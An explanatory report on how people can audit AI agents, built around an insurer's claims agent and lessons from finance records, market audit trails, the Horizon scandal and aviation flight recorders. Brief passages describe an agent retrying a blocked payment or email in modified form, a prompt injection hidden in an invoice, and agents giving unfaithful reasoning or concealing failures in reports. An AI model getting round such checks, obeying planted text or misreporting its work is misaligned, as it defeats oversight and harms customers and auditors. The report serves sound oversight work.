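# Human auditability of AI systems: what reviewers need to inspect and how much they can review

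## What it means for a person to audit an AI system

An audit is an independent check, against evidence, of whether an organisation or system followed the rules. Accountants have long audited company books, and hospitals, schools and public agencies have their own forms of audit, but auditing AI systems is more recent. An AI system is auditable by people when someone who was not present when it acted can find out what it did, on what inputs, under whose authority and why, and can check the answer against evidence.

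Published definitions of auditability differ in breadth. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines it as the capacity of an AI system for independent assessment against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a narrower definition for AI that acts on its own, which requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify the AI's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. The narrower definition is more useful for setting up a review because reviewers can easily test it by picking an action from last month and trying to reconstruct it.

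### An insurer's agent and the record it leaves

An insurer might let an AI system settle its household claims. The system reads each claim, checks a database of insurance policies, decides what the insurer owes and pays it, 10,000 times a day. One customer reports that a burst pipe has ruined her kitchen floor, and she sends photographs and an invoice for $3,400. The system pays her $1,900. Three months later she complains, and somebody has to find out why she got that amount.

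The central part of an AI system is a model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, so a 3,000-word policy document is about 4,000 tokens. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer or action.

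An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as databases, browsers or payment systems, whereas a model alone only produces output. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes two other parts of an agent that matter to a reviewer. The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding is the code that passes text between the model and its tools. A tool call is one request from the agent to another program, together with the result. In the kitchen floor case, the agent made at least two tool calls, a query to the policy database and an order to the payment system.

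A log is a time-ordered record of events that a system writes automatically. A transcript is the full record of one agent run, including its instructions, reasoning text, tool calls and results. An audit trail is a set of linked records that lets a reviewer trace an outcome back to its inputs, authority and steps, and trace forward from those to the outcome. The transcript of the kitchen-floor claim might show the payment order for $1,900, while the audit trail would also link that order to the version of the customer's policy then in force, the rule that let the agent pay without asking anyone, and the bank's confirmation.

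These records matter more than they would for a human claims handler, whom the insurer could question later. A language model retains nothing from a finished run except what the software around it stored. If someone asks three months later why it made a decision, it generates a new answer from whatever text is in its input at that time.

### What an auditor has to establish

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats auditability as a means to accountability, which it defines as an auditor's ability to determine whether a system complied with a rule and, if not, who was responsible. For any action, the paper has the auditor ask what happened, in what context, whether the action complied, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy.

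An ordinary log can fail on any of these. Suppose the insurer's log shows that the agent queried the policy database, but omits the policy number and the terms that came back. Nobody could reconstruct the query from that record. Context is easier to lose. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that sends a modified version of an email after a compliance check blocks the original. Similarly, the insurer's agent might have ordered a payment of $3,400, hit a spending limit, and tried again with $1,900. If the log recorded only the successful payment, the $1,900 would look like an assessment of the damage.

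If a necessary field is missing, the auditor can find neither compliance nor violation, a result Nian and colleagues call undecidable. They prove that if a rule depends on a field the log never captures, other entries cannot settle whether the agent kept the rule. The proof covers only rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". A person has to judge whether $1,900 was a fair sum for the floor.

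Some failures appear only when a reviewer compares many cases. Verma and colleagues cite the news organisation ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, which the US justice system used to predict reoffending. The audit revealed racial bias against defendants of colour, which one defendant's file could not have shown. Likewise, if the insurer's agent pays less in some districts than in others for the same damage, each transcript may look reasonable alone.

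*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) deals with statements that cover many actions, such as "a person approves every large payment". Before anyone opens a record, the statement has to specify the rule and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and how the auditor will decide. "Our agent is safe" fails at this stage because it specifies none of these. The insurer's statement might become "every payment above $5,000 that the agent ordered in March had prior approval under version 3 of the payment rules, according to the approval server's log and the bank's records".

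An auditor can find the statement supported, contradicted or undecidable. One authenticated payment that broke the rule is enough to contradict it, even if half the other records are lost. Supporting it is harder, because the auditor needs evidence that the records captured every payment in the period and that every payment followed the rule. An operator who says "always" must therefore prove much more than a critic, who needs only one exception.

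### Transparency, explainability and monitoring

Transparency means that information about a system's design, data and use is available. The insurer could publish the name of its model, a description of the training data and a summary of its payment rules, and the customer would still not know what happened to her claim. It could also publish nothing but keep records that let an authorised auditor reconstruct every payment. Verma and colleagues therefore hold that a system can be auditable without being transparent or explainable, though they think both qualities help the auditor.

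Explainability concerns whether people can understand how a system reached its result. In everyday use, the explanation is often a reason the system gives, such as "the policy excludes labour costs". An auditor has to check whether the policy contains that exclusion and whether the agent retrieved the clause before it decided, because a plausible reason is weak evidence without a record to support it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents gave reasoning that did not reflect what drove their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures.

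Monitoring means watching a running system for signs of trouble, usually with automatic alarms. An alarm at the insurer might go off if total payments doubled within an hour, but one customer receiving $1,500 less than her invoice would not trigger it. Monitoring and auditing can use the same logs, and the Singapore Consensus asks organisations that deploy agents to run alerts on their audit data. But an auditor who arrives three months later can't use a dashboard that shows only the last ten minutes and stores nothing.

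### Approval, supervision and reconstruction

Approval takes place before the system acts. The software holds an action and shows a person an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or refuse it. The insurer might require approval for payments above $5,000 and let the rest through. Passing a case from the automated process to a human reviewer in this way is called escalation. The approver can stop a bad payment before any money moves, but has to decide without knowing how the payment will turn out, and usually with only the information in the prompt.

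The software for this adds little delay. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call and blocked all 48 attacks in a curated test set, but it also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At the insurer, with two tool calls per claim, that rate would produce 240 needless stops a day. A small test set cannot establish the rate for a real insurer, but the calculation shows that the main burden is the work of the people who must handle the stops.

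Supervision takes place while the agent runs. Mitchell and colleagues use "human oversight" for the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override automated behaviour, and "human in the loop" for arrangements in which people actively take part in the system's operation. They argue that people need to watch agents in real time because nobody can list all their possible sequences of actions beforehand, and because some mistakes are serious or irreversible. A supervisor has time to step in when an agent spends an afternoon changing a company's software, but when an agent handles each claim in seconds, a supervisor at the insurer could realistically watch only the stream of claims as a whole.

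Reconstruction starts after the run is over, often because someone has complained. By then the reviewer knows the outcome and can compare the case with similar ones, but it is too late to stop a payment, and the reviewer depends on what the software recorded at the time. Nian and colleagues describe a partial remedy for lost logs. They use hidden statistical signals in the text that agents write, which let an auditor with the right key infer which agent wrote each passage. With all identifying labels removed, the method was only about 22% to 24% accurate, compared with at most 4% for the other methods they tested. The signals therefore carry some information, but they are too unreliable to replace a log.

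An auditor can also inspect the agent's code and settings before it handles any claim. This is worth doing, but Zhao observes that a configuration shows only what an agent could do, so the auditor needs the record of a run to see what it did. For example, a setting that requires approval for payments above $5,000 is not evidence that anyone approved a particular payment in March.

### Who reviews, and what they need to answer

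A reviewer is a person who inspects an AI system's actions or records, before or after the system acts. People in several different jobs can be reviewers, and a record that is useful to one of them may be useless to another.

| Reviewer | Questions about the insurer's agent | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's staff | Should this payment go out? Is the agent working normally today? | The case at hand and the day's logs |
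| Internal auditor | Do the insurer's controls work, and does the agent keep to the insurer's own rules? | Records across many cases, and the rules in force at the time |
| External auditor | Is what the insurer states about its agent true? | The same records, with some assurance that the insurer has not selected or altered them |
| Regulator | Did the insurer obey the law, towards this customer and towards all of them? | Records that the law entitles it to demand |
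| Accident investigator | What caused the harm, and what would prevent a repeat? | Full transcripts, system documentation and details of the tools |
| Person affected | Why did I get this amount, is it right, and how do I contest it? | The facts and the rule behind the decision, in plain words |

Internal auditors usually have the easiest access and the least credibility outside the firm. Verma and colleagues attribute this lack of credibility partly to organisations running internal audits differently and partly to firms rarely sharing the results. External auditors can be independent standards bodies, audit firms, researchers or civil society groups. In the European Union, they can also be notified bodies, which member states designate to assess whether certain high-risk products meet the law. An external auditor who starts only after deployment may find a problem after it has already done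 harm.

The accident investigator needs the most detail. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an incident into system factors, such as training data or a faulty system prompt; contextual factors, such as the material the agent read; and cognitive errors in how the agent understood or acted on it. Suppose a fraudster hides a line in a plumber's invoice that tells the agent to pay the maximum. Planting instructions in material that an agent reads is called prompt injection. The investigator would want the invoice as the agent received it, the agent's chain of thought and the code that should have screened the document. Ezell and colleagues note that public incident databases seldom hold this information, because contributions are voluntary and the information is sensitive. They therefore want developers and deployers to keep this information and give investigators access on request.

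The customer has the narrowest question and the most direct stake in the answer. She needs enough information to see whether the insurer applied the right rule to the right facts. She does not need 10,000 transcripts, and other customers' privacy is a good reason not to give them to her. The European Commission's expert group on AI put auditability next to "adequate and accessible redress" in its 2019 ethics guidelines, which Verma and colleagues quote.

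### The outside auditors in the laws of 2026

Several American laws of 2026 give outside auditors a formal role. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to hire a third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other or tie payment to the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, although the developer may require the review to take place at its own premises and restrict note-taking.

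This auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the Act's requirements on managing catastrophic risk, including those for its published safety framework and reports. The Act defines such risk by events like the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, so the auditor would have no reason to open the file on a kitchen floor.

California's *AB 1405* (2026), in the text that CalMatters publishes, bars anyone from conducting a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state. This is an assessment of the controls, processes or systems around an AI system that are necessary for compliance with state law, so it could cover audits of insurers as well as developers. AB 1405 does not itself require any company to be audited. Registered auditors may not evaluate their own work, and their reports must disclose any material gaps in the evidence or access they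 had. That disclosure should make it harder to present an inconclusive result as a clean one. A companion law, SB 813, sets up a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations from 1 January, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

The EU AI Act instead requires high-risk systems to be capable of automatic logging, starting in December 2027. None of these laws guarantees that a person will look at any particular decision.

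### Evidence, and someone able to use it

The insurer can answer its customer only if two conditions hold. The first is that sound evidence exists. The log must have captured the policy terms and the blocked payment, nobody can have removed or rewritten entries since, and the record must be tamper-evident, meaning a reviewer can detect any later change.

The second condition is that a person has the time and ability to use it. At one minute per claim, reading a day's 10,000 claims would take about 167 hours, or the full working day of 21 people, and a minute is not long enough to check an invoice against a policy. Reviewers also miss some errors in the claims they read. The detection rate is the share of real errors put before a reviewer that the reviewer notices. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it, lowers this rate.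 Mitchell and colleagues warn that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. An insurer can meet either condition without the other, so spending money on better logs does not by itself give reviewers time to read them.

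## How finance makes transactions auditable

Financial auditors face the same difficulty as the insurer's reviewers. A large company makes far more payments than anyone could check, the people who record them may be careless or dishonest, and auditors examine the records months later. Accountants and financial regulators have responded with rules on how records must connect, who may write them and who keeps them.

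### Following a figure in both directions

Each source document, such as an invoice, contract or bank confirmation, supports an entry in a company's ledger, the running record of its transactions. The ledger's totals supply the figures in the published accounts. An auditor can trace a published figure back to its source documents, or a document forward to the accounts.

Auditors call the backward direction vouching. At the insurer, an auditor might start with the total for household claims paid in March, pick one payment of $1,900 from the ledger, and ask for the customer's claim, the plumber's invoice and the bank's confirmation. If the payment has no claim, somebody may have invented the customer. Vouching catches entries that are too large or should not be in the accounts.

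Auditors call the forward direction tracing, and they use it to find omissions. The auditor picks a claim from the insurer's incoming mail and looks for the matching entry in the ledger. If the claim was valid but has no entry, the accounts leave out money that the insurer owes.

Neither test can replace the other. Vouching starts from entries in the ledger, so even vouching every entry would not uncover a missing claim. Tracing can also miss the claim if the bookkeepers supply the documents, because they can leave it out of both the documents and the ledger. Auditors prefer to start from a list that somebody else keeps, such as the mail server's record of incoming messages, or from forms with printed serial numbers, where a missing form leaves a gap. They usually test a sample, whether they are vouching or tracing.

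A reviewer who works only from the agent's payment log is vouching, and will miss any claim that the agent closed without payment or never opened. To find those claims, the reviewer has to start from the claims customers sent and follow each one to its outcome.

A complete chain of records can still end in a forged document. When the amount justifies the effort, the auditor writes directly to the supplier or the bank and compares the reply with the file. This can expose a forgery because both parties to a payment keep their own record of it, and a dishonest bookkeeper controls only one of them.

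### Separation of duties

A clerk who can approve a payment, send the money and write the ledger entry can steal and hide the theft. Companies therefore divide four tasks among different people: authorising a transaction, handling the money, recording it, and comparing the record with an outside source such as the bank statement. A thief then needs an accomplice, and more than one person has a chance to catch a mistake.

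The British bank Barings collapsed in February 1995 after failing to separate trading from record-keeping. Nick Leeson ran both its futures trading in Singapore and the office that settled and recorded the trades, so he could hide his losses in an account he controlled. The losses reached £827 million.

An AI agent can easily end up in Leeson's position. The simplest way to set up the insurer's agent is to give it one login that can change a customer's bank details, approve a claim, order the payment and write the log. A fraudster whose prompt injection succeeded would then control every step. The insurer could instead let the payment system enforce the spending limit, have a separate program write the log where the agent cannot edit it, and have finance staff compare the payments with the bank statement each day.

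Having a second agent approve a transaction offers less protection than it seems to if both agents run on the same model. They can misread an invoice in the same way without any contact, whereas two clerks would have to agree to commit a fraud together.

### Preserving records under Rule 17a-4

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) governs how broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, preserve their records. From 1997, firms keeping electronic records had to use storage that nobody could overwrite or erase, known as "write once, read many" or WORM. In the *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*, which explained why the agency was changing the rule, the SEC's chair compared WORM storage to burning a CD.

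In October 2022 the SEC added an alternative that lets a firm use storage in which staff can change or delete records, provided that the system keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail from which it can recreate the original. According to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), the trail must include every modification and deletion, the date and time of each action that creates, changes or deletes a record, and, where applicable, the identity of the person who did it. It must also include any other information needed to show that the record is authentic. The compliance date was 3 May 2023.

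WORM storage protects the original record from later changes, but a correction has to go in as a new record, and the reader must find both. An audit trail can show the original and the correction together, but it is only as reliable as the program that writes it. An administrator who can switch that program off or edit its output may be able to change a record undetected, unless the firm adds a safeguard such as a hash chain, which makes each entry depend on the one before. Neither option tests whether the original record was true, so a firm can preserve a false invoice for years under either one.

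The audit-trail requirement also applies only to final records that the rules require a firm to keep, as WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) points out. For example, a broker-dealer must keep a daily record of its purchases and sales, but the audit trail need not cover each update during the day. For an AI agent, the same limit would exclude much of what an investigator wants. It might preserve the agent's order for $1,900 but not a blocked attempt to pay more.

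Regulators also need to be able to obtain the records. Before the change, each firm had to engage a third party that could download its electronic records and that promised in writing to give regulators what they needed. A firm can now designate one of its own executives instead, who may appoint up to two employees as substitutes and up to three specialists to help. This spares the firm from hiring an outsider but puts its own staff in charge of giving regulators the records.

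Many firms store their records with a cloud provider. The provider may sign a simpler promise not to obstruct regulators, but only if the firm can retrieve and decrypt the records without the provider's help. If the SEC asks, the firm must supply a record and its audit trail in a format that commonly used systems can read. The insurer would fail both tests if an AI vendor held its agent's transcripts, had to decrypt them for the insurer, and kept them in a format that only the vendor's software could open.

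### The crash of 6 May 2010

Rules for individual firms did not give regulators a usable record of the whole market. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US shares lost nearly $1 trillion in market value and recovered within minutes. According to Better Markets (2026), an advocacy group for financial regulation, some shares fell to $1 while others rose above $100,000.

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures trading, took almost five months to complete their account of the market events of 6 May 2010. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the preliminary findings to 18 May and the final ones to 30 September. For a full analysis, SEC staff needed to rebuild the limit order books, which list the outstanding offers to buy and sell each security at each price. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) says that they could not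 do this accurately or comprehensively from the existing audit trails.

Much of the data existed, but it was scattered and hard to combine. Regulators could use a system called electronic blue sheets to request records of completed trades from brokers, but not of orders that customers had changed or cancelled. The blue sheets gave the date of a trade but not its time. Rebuilding one day's trading in one security could take hundreds of requests, and the same customer might appear under different names at different brokers.

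The Order Audit Trail System (OATS) recorded orders but left out activity on the exchanges and all options trading. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, ran more than 150 checks on every event that firms reported to OATS, or over 40 billion checks a day. Almost 425,000 reports a day failed and went back for correction.

Those corrections dealt only with contradictions within one firm's reports. If a broker reported sending an order to a second broker, and the second never reported receiving it, neither firm corrected the mismatch. About 0.5% of each day's events remained unmatched in the winter of 2011–12, and over a 26-month period the share was more than double that.

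The audit trails also generally named the broker that handled an order but not the customer behind it, so automatic surveillance analyzed the combined trading of all a broker's customers. Innocent orders from different customers could look suspicious together, and many honest orders could hide one customer's manipulation. An insurer would recreate this problem if it ran several AI agents under a single login. It could also recreate the mismatches if its agent, policy database and payment system each kept an orderly log but shared no claim number. A reviewer would then have to match the entries by time and amount.

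### How the Consolidated Audit Trail links events

Twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed a single record covering all US exchanges. It adopted the requirement as Rule 613 in 2012 and approved the detailed plan in 2016. In July 2024, 14 years after the crash, the exchanges and FINRA reported that the record, called the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), was fully in place.

Exchanges and brokers report each order's origin, every transfer to another firm, every change, and its execution or cancellation. Rule 613 required them to report the date and time, the terms of the order, the firm involved and a code for the customer. The SEC first wanted each order to carry one identifier throughout its life. After industry comments, it required only that the central database be able to link the events afterwards.

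The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the method as a daisy chain. In a simplified case, a customer asks a broker to buy 1,000 shares. The broker labels the order A17 and passes it to a second broker, which labels it B902 and reports that B902 came from A17. The second broker sends 600 shares to one exchange and 400 to another, and each exchange reports the label B902 next to its own. The central database follows these pairs of labels and gives every event the same CAT-Order-ID. A reviewer can then trace either purchase back to the customer's order, or trace the order to both purchases.

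Under the 2016 plan, the CAT was expected to take in more than 58 billion records a day. In 2024 it took in 154 trillion events, or about 611 billion per trading day, more than ten times as many. Nobody reads the whole record, but an investigator can use its links to pull out one customer's orders. The SEC has cited CAT data in prosecuting an alleged $47 million front-running scheme, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. Front-running means trading ahead of a customer's order to profit from the price movement that order will cause.

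### What the trail costs, and what regulators cut

The SEC estimated in 2016 that the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The original 2025 budget was about $249 million, and the 2026 budget, after several rounds of savings, is about $156 million. Cloud computing is the largest expense. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) reports cloud fees of $136 million for 109 trillion events in 2022 and $135 million for 154 trillion in 2024. The cloud cost per million events fell from about $1.25 to $0.88.

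At the 2024 price, recording 20 events for each of the insurer's 10,000 daily claims would cost less than 20 cents a day. The insurer would pay more than that because it lacks the CAT's enormous scale and an agent's transcript is much longer than a trading event. It would still probably spend far more on reviewers' wages than on storage.

Regulators saved money on the CAT by collecting less data, linking records more slowly and deleting data sooner. In February 2025 the SEC let firms stop reporting the names, addresses and birth years of individual US customers. In January 2026 it extended the exemption to all customers and required that the details already in the CAT be deleted. These changes also answered critics who considered collecting personal data invasive. Investigators can still use a code to follow one customer across several brokers, but they have to ask a broker for the customer's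 name.

In September 2025 the SEC dropped the requirement to link each day's events by the following day, and in March 2026 it wrote this change into the plan. Regulators now routinely receive linked and corrected data on the sixth day after a trade, one day later than before. They can request an earlier version, but each request costs an estimated $8,000 to $12,000. The March decision also allows the operators to delete data after three years instead of the six previously required (SEC, 2026).

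Deleting records sooner can stop an investigation that starts late, though it does little harm to one that starts promptly. An insurer that copied the three-year limit could not reconstruct a payment for a customer who complained in the fourth year.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The CAT is now owned by 29 exchanges and other self-regulators, and the SEC concluded that this arrangement made it hard to administer, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. Firms would report substantially the same data to the SEC or a body it designates. Congress would fund the system, and the SEC would recover the money through fees on the exchanges, which are likely to pass them on.

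The proposal would keep the CAT, which the conservative manifesto *Project 2025* had called for abolishing. It would also take the record away from exchanges whose own activity it covers. In June, Better Markets had urged the SEC not to dismantle the CAT any further.

### European rules on clocks and decision-makers

The European Union's trading rules require especially precise records of when an event happened and who decided on it. Trading venues and their members must synchronise their clocks with Coordinated Universal Time, the international standard. Under technical standards that took effect in January 2018, a clock used for high-frequency algorithmic trading may be off by at most 100 microseconds (0.1 milliseconds). The limit is one millisecond for most other electronic trading and one second for trading by voice.

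These limits let an auditor put events from different firms in order. If two firms' clocks are each within 100 microseconds of the standard, they differ by at most 200, so events more than 200 microseconds apart will be recorded in the correct order. If the events are closer together, the auditor cannot be sure which came first.

The insurer's clocks do not need microsecond accuracy, but an inaccurate clock could still mislead its auditor. Suppose the agent orders a payment one second before a manager approves it, and the approval server's clock runs two seconds slow. The combined record will show the approval one second before the payment, so the auditor will not see that the payment broke the rule.

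Firms must also report which person or algorithm made the investment decision and which was responsible for executing it. They identify a person by a personal identifier, such as a national identity number, and an algorithm by a code unique to that set of program code or trading strategy, which the firm may not reuse for another. A regulator can then collect all of one algorithm's trades across every market and separate them from trades that people chose.

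An insurer could give its agent a code in the same way, but it would have to issue a new one whenever it changed the model or the system prompt, since either change can alter what the agent pays. Because a code cannot be held responsible for a decision, the insurer would also need to record who put that version into service and who had the power to stop it.

### The Horizon records

The British Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon in 1999, built and run by a company that is now part of Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, who run local branches as independent businesses, had to cover any shortfalls it showed. By 2015 British courts had convicted more than 900 of them, typically for theft, fraud or false accounting, in cases that relied on Horizon's data. Seema Misra went to prison in 2010, while pregnant, over about £74,000 supposedly missing from her branch in Surrey.

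More than 500 sub-postmasters later sued the Post Office in *Bates v Post Office*. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. It also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete transactions in those accounts remotely, without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had denied this for years. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by legislation in 2024.

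Horizon produced plenty of records, but they were poor evidence because the Post Office controlled them and brought many of the prosecutions. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. A sub-postmaster could hardly find such evidence without seeing Fujitsu's list of known errors and a record of the changes Fujitsu made remotely.

The insurer's customer would be in a similar position if the only evidence about her claim were a log that the insurer could edit. An independent copy would help her, as would a list of everyone who had changed the log. She would also need to know about the system's faults, because a tamper-evident record can still contain a wrong figure that a bug produced.

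### Audits without enough evidence

Even with good records, an auditor may not do enough work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors select individual audits and check whether the auditor gathered enough appropriate evidence to support the opinion it signed. According to the PCAOB's staff, the auditor failed to do so in 39% of the audits they inspected in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest firms, the rate was 20%, down from 26%.

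An auditor can reach the right conclusion on thin evidence, so these figures do not mean that 39% of the accounts were wrong. Inspectors also choose many audits for their higher risk of error, so the figures do not represent all audits. But these auditors were trained professionals who worked to detailed standards and knew an inspector might check their files. AI auditors have had much less time to develop standards or inspections. An insurer that hires one should ask a second reviewer to repeat part of the work from the original records.

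### What carries over to AI

The insurer can use linked identifiers almost exactly as finance does. It can attach one claim number to the customer's email, every tool call, every approval and the bank's confirmation, so that a reviewer can trace the claim from the email to the confirmation or back. It can also have both sides report each transfer, as the CAT does. If the agent and the payment system each log the same order under the same number, a reviewer can easily see when one side's entry is missing.

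The insurer can also name the person responsible for each version of the agent and separate the power to approve payments from the power to order them. Independent custody is harder because transcripts contain customers' private details. The insurer could store a protected copy with an outside firm and let the auditor open it only for a particular case. Similarly, the CAT now holds a code for each customer while the broker keeps the name.

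Financial methods help less with checking an agent's reasoning than with checking its payments. A reviewer can compare a payment with the bank's record and the supplier's copy of the invoice, but usually has no outside record to confirm that the reason the agent gave for choosing an amount was the real one.

The largest difference from finance is that many AI decisions have no single right answer. If the insurer has agreed to pay $3,400, a reviewer can check by arithmetic whether $3,400 left the bank. How much the insurer owes for a ruined floor depends on the cause of the damage, the age of the floor and the wording of the policy. Two competent assessors may disagree, and the amount can be unfair even if every link in the audit trail is sound.

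Company accounts also contain figures that no document can confirm, such as a bank's estimate of how many of its loans will go bad. Under US auditing standards, an auditor can test an estimate in three ways: examine the method, data and assumptions behind it; make an independent estimate; or look at what happened afterwards. A reviewer could use all three on the kitchen floor claim by checking whether the agent applied the right clause to the right facts, asking an assessor who has not seen the $1,900 figure to value the damage, and comparing the $1,900 with the final repair bill. If the assessor valued the damage at $2,800 to $3,400, the insurer would have to explain why it paid so little. But if the range were $1,500 to $3,400, the assessor's valuation alone would not show that $1,900 was an error.

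## How aviation records flights and investigates accidents

Air accident investigators have to establish what an aircraft did and why its crew acted as they did, sometimes after everyone on board has died. Airliners therefore carry two recorders, commonly called black boxes. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed and the positions of the controls. The cockpit voice recorder stores conversation and other sounds in the cockpit.

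### The flight data recorder

Governments decide what a flight data recorder must store. In the US, *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, a federal regulation published online in the eCFR, lists 91 parameters, or measured quantities. Airliners built after 19 August 2002 must record the first 88, although some of these are required only if the aircraft already has an instrument that measures them. The last three apply only to the Boeing 737's rudder system.

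The list of required parameters grew as investigators found that they needed data the recorders had not stored. The first US requirement, in 1958, covered five parameters, according to PlaneFYI's *Flight Data Recorder (FDR)*, an aviation reference page. In 1987 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, required 6, 11 or 17, depending on the age of the aircraft or its design. Two Boeing 737s later rolled suddenly out of control and crashed, one at Colorado Springs in 1991 and one near Pittsburgh in 1994. Neither recorder had stored the rudder's position, and investigators took years to trace the crashes to the rudder. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, asked for more parameters, and the FAA's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1997) added them.

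The regulations also fix how accurately and how often the recorder takes each measurement. These intervals for newer airliners come from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix M to Part 121* (2012):

| Parameter | Time between samples |
|---|---|
| Vertical acceleration | 0.125 seconds |
| Pitch (how far the nose points up or down) | 0.25 seconds |
| Altitude and airspeed | 1 second |
| Hydraulic pressure | 2 seconds |
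| Landing gear position | 4 seconds |
| Air pressure setting chosen for the altimeter | 64 seconds |

A jolt can be over in a fraction of a second, whereas a crew resets the altimeter only a few times in a flight.

The flight recorder stores separate measurements for different stages of one action. For example, it records how far the pilot moved the control column, how far the control surface on the tail moved, and how the aircraft's pitch changed. If the tail surface moved but the pilot had not touched the column, investigators know to examine the autopilot and the mechanism between the column and the tail surface.

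The recorder has to run from the start of the take-off roll to the end of the landing roll and keep the last 25 hours of data. It stores coded signals, so the airline must also keep the documents investigators need to convert them into feet, degrees and other units.

An armoured case protects the memory. Under the industry standard, ED-112A, the memory must survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100°C and the water pressure at a depth of 6,000 metres. A beacon helps searchers find the recorder under water. In 2011 a search team raised the recorders of Air France flight 447 from a depth of about 3,900 metres in the Atlantic, almost two years after the crash, and investigators could still read their data.

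### From two hours of sound to 25

The voice recorder's main microphone is usually on the overhead panel between the two pilots. It picks up speech, engine noise, warning horns and switch clicks. According to the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), investigators use these sounds to work out engine speed or when a system failed, and the conversation to judge whether the crew were tired, distracted or overloaded.

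The first voice recorders, in 1966, kept 30 minutes of sound. The US requirement later rose to two hours, after which the recorder overwrites its oldest audio. Two hours is usually enough after a crash, because the loss of electrical power stops the recorder, but often too short when an aircraft lands safely and somebody realises only later how close it came to an accident.

In July 2017, an Air Canada crew cleared to land at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway. The aircraft descended to 100 feet and flew over airliners on the taxiway before it began to climb. The FAA lists a 46-hour delay before notification, and by then the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten its audio of the approach. The NTSB still identified several serious safety problems, but it had no direct evidence of how the pilots made their decisions or what they thought they were looking at.

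The NTSB listed 14 cases of overwritten recordings between 2003 and 2018, and in October 2018 it recommended that recorders keep at least 25 hours. By January 2024 it had counted at least 14 more investigations that lost evidence to overwriting. Europe has required 25-hour recorders on large new aircraft since January 2021. The US Congress passed a similar requirement in May 2024, and the FAA issued its final rule on 2 February 2026.

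That rule already covers airliners built since 16 May 2025. The FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, a notice to operators from August 2026, sets out the remaining dates. Other new aircraft that need a voice recorder come under the rule from February 2027 or February 2029, depending on weight. Airlines must also refit their existing airliners by 16 May 2030, under the 2024 law rather than the FAA's rule.

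A 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one, and the FAA estimates the cost for all new US aircraft at $6.6 million a year. Commenters wrote more about privacy than about the FAA's economic analysis. Pilots' unions feared that airlines or prosecutors would use the recordings against crews, and some commenters expected pilots to speak less freely. The FAA is not allowed to use a recording to fine pilots or take away their licences, but it has no control over what an airline does with a recorder once it is returned. The agency decided that the value to investigators outweighed the privacy concerns.

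The new recorder keeps only the last 25 hours of powered time. If the Air Canada aircraft had stayed powered for all 46 hours, even it would have overwritten the recording of the approach.

### Why the investigator is separate

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation sets the international rules for accident investigation. Under these rules, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The rules also require each country to have an investigating authority independent of its aviation regulator. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation, and the countries of the airline and the manufacturer may send representatives.

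The United States separated accident investigation from regulation in 1975, when the NTSB left the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. The FAA approves aircraft designs and inspects factories and airlines, so its own mistakes may have contributed to an accident. If it also led the investigation, its staff would have to judge their colleagues' work.

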